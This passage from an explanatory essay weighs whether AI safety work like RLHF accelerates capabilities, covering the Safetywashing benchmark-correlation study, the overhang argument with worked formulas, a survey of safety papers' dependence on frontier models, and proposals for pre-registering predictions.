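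Hendrycks agreed that the balance was the underlying goal, but he still wanted researchers to aim for the smallest possible externalities, because competition and wishful thinking distort their estimates. In the example with $X=1$, the second project loses its advantage only if its researchers underestimate the acceleration more than ninefold. Such an error is possible, since the highest estimate for RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect was about 150 times the lowest. With $X=0.1$, the underestimate would have to be more than ninetyfold, and a strict rule against externalities would usually give up too much safety.

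### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

The safety gained is also easy to misjudge. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, which they used as each model's capability score, captured 78% of the variation in scores among base models and 71% among chat models.

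They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties among the $n$ models,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If two rankings of five models are the same except that two neighbors trade places, the correlation is 90%.

| Test of alignment with human preferences | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
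|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (a model grades answers to 80 sets of questions) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (the public votes between two answers) | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two alignment tests correlated with capability about as strongly as the capability tests did with each other. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher alignment score as safety progress, which is what the paper's title refers to.

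The correlation may exist partly because companies that buy more computing power can also pay for more human feedback. That can't fully explain it, because MT-Bench scores had a 64.2% correlation with capability even among base models, which aren't trained on human feedback. Unlike the InstructGPT experiment, the correlations also don't measure what RLHF does to a particular model.

The results weaken any claim that a higher preference score is itself a gain in safety. Christiano's model assumes that the work improves safety. He suspected that many people who call a project harmful actually doubt that it improves safety at all, and thought they should argue that point directly, since useless work would be a bad choice even if it didn't speed up capabilities.

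### Testing the overhang argument

Christiano also defended RLHF by saying that holding it back would create an overhang, with slower progress now and faster, more abrupt progress later. Conjecture answered that small early advances compound, so a slight acceleration today could bring catastrophe much closer.

Compounding doesn't have that effect. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery adds 2% at once. Every later level then arrives earlier by

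$$365\times\frac{\ln 1.02}{\ln 2}\approx 10\text{ days},$$

whether the discovery comes this year or in ten years. As one commenter pointed out under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, this is just the time that everyone else would have needed to make the same 2%. The same holds for any kind of growth in which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached.

The overhang argument assumes that speed depends on other things too. Companies need time to build data centers, train staff and develop products, and they go on doing so while a useful method is missing. Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. In general, let $f$ be the number of years by which it comes forward. People lose one year at today's level of AI and get back $1-f$ years at a later, more advanced level. If a later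 year is worth $v$ times as much for preparation, they break even when

$$v(1-f)=1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad v=\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

With $f=0.5$, later years must be worth twice as much. With $f=0.8$, they must be worth five times as much, and with $f=1$ no value is high enough. Christiano thought safety research becomes far more useful as the danger gets closer, but he still believed that faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about GPT-3. He used the overhang only to argue that faster progress was less harmful than it looked.

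His estimate of $f$ is the weakest part. A chatbot that excites investors also speeds up data center construction and staff training, which pushes $f$ toward 1. The spending boom after ChatGPT suggests this effect can be large. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, described unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies, in which large advances did not seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards. If there were an overhang, progress should have slowed. The researcher called the work very preliminary, with limited data and no rigorous statistics, so it is only weak evidence against Christiano's estimate.

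The argument also assumes that someone will eventually use the missing method and that using it is not the last step to dangerous AI. If it were the last step, using the method sooner would bring the danger sooner. RLHF fits both assumptions fairly well, since it was quick to develop once a company wanted it and powerful AI did not follow immediately. But if others can develop a method quickly, early work on it brings its adoption forward only slightly, so that work does little harm even without the overhang argument.

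### Whether safety research needs better models

Some AI companies give a more direct reason for accepting faster progress, saying that safety researchers need advanced models to study. In 2026 a forum user tested this claim on 521 safety papers and posts, nearly all from 2019 to 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was able to score 477 of them on how much their main result depended on frontier models, meaning the most capable models at the time.

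| What the main result needed | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 59 | 12.4% |
| Models below the frontier | 248 | 52.0% |
| Models below the frontier, though stronger ones helped | 157 | 32.9% |
| Frontier models | 13 | 2.7% |

Among the most cited quarter of papers, 7.3% needed frontier models. The share was highest, at 8.9%, in research on monitoring and controlling models that might work against their developers. This research is hard to test on a model too weak to attempt such behavior. None of the 43 theoretical papers needed frontier models.

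The low figure for frontier dependence is fairly robust. When the forum user rewrote the instructions to favor the companies' view, the model still classified only 5% of a 100-paper sample as dependent on frontier models. But a hand check covered only ten papers, and the model's score matched in five. The dataset also excludes unpublished work inside the leading companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably greatest.

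A more basic limit of the study is that a model below the frontier in 2025 may have been better than anything available in 2021. The share of work that needed no frontier model and gained nothing from stronger ones fell from 88% before 2023 to 61% in 2023, possibly because researchers now had capable chat models to study. Progress in capabilities, including RLHF, may therefore have helped safety research a good deal. The study does suggest that most researchers could have waited for a given model and still done their work, which supports Christiano's view that nobody should build bigger models sooner just to study them.

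Some safety researchers now want to speed up only the skills that alignment research needs, such as reasoning about questions with no checkable answer. A critic replied in a forum essay that ordinary AI research probably needs the same skills. The critic also doubted that these skills could still be easy to improve if AI companies had already found every easy improvement.

### Writing the estimate down in advance

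Most estimates for RLHF come from people who already knew about ChatGPT. Researchers starting a project today can record their estimates before they publish. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the record has to include predictions that people can check.

| What to record before publishing | How to check it later |
|---|---|
| Who will use the method, and for what | Products and papers over the next two years |
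| How often people will prefer it to the closest substitute | A test by another group with equal budgets |
| The chance that an independent group publishes the same idea within a year | Later papers, and interviews with people who dropped the idea |
| Which safety projects need the method, and when they will start | Whether those projects took place and worked |
| How much acceleration would have changed the decision | An updated estimate from someone outside the project |

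Suppose that in early 2018 two members of OpenAI's team had each written down the chance that an unconnected group would train a language model on human ratings by the end of 2019. A group at Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan did so in September 2019. Forecasts are commonly scored by squaring their distance from the outcome, with lower scores being better, so a forecast of 70% would have scored $(1-0.7)^2=0.09$ and one of 10% would have scored 0.81. Habryka and Christiano could then have argued about the adoption delay using written predictions instead of memories of old conversations.

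Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet, a form on which researchers assess the risks of their own safety papers. Researchers could also use it to record predictions like these. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability, which they can calculate before release. If publishing a prediction would draw attention to a dangerous idea, the researcher can leave a sealed copy with someone outside the project.

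A few records would give a poor estimate of the average $B$. If only one project in 20 speeds up capabilities noticeably, 20 records have a 36% chance of including no such project, and it takes about 60 to bring that chance down to 5%. Whoever collects the records would have to choose projects before anyone knew how they turned out, because people remember cases like RLHF for their large effects and forget the projects that sped up nothing.
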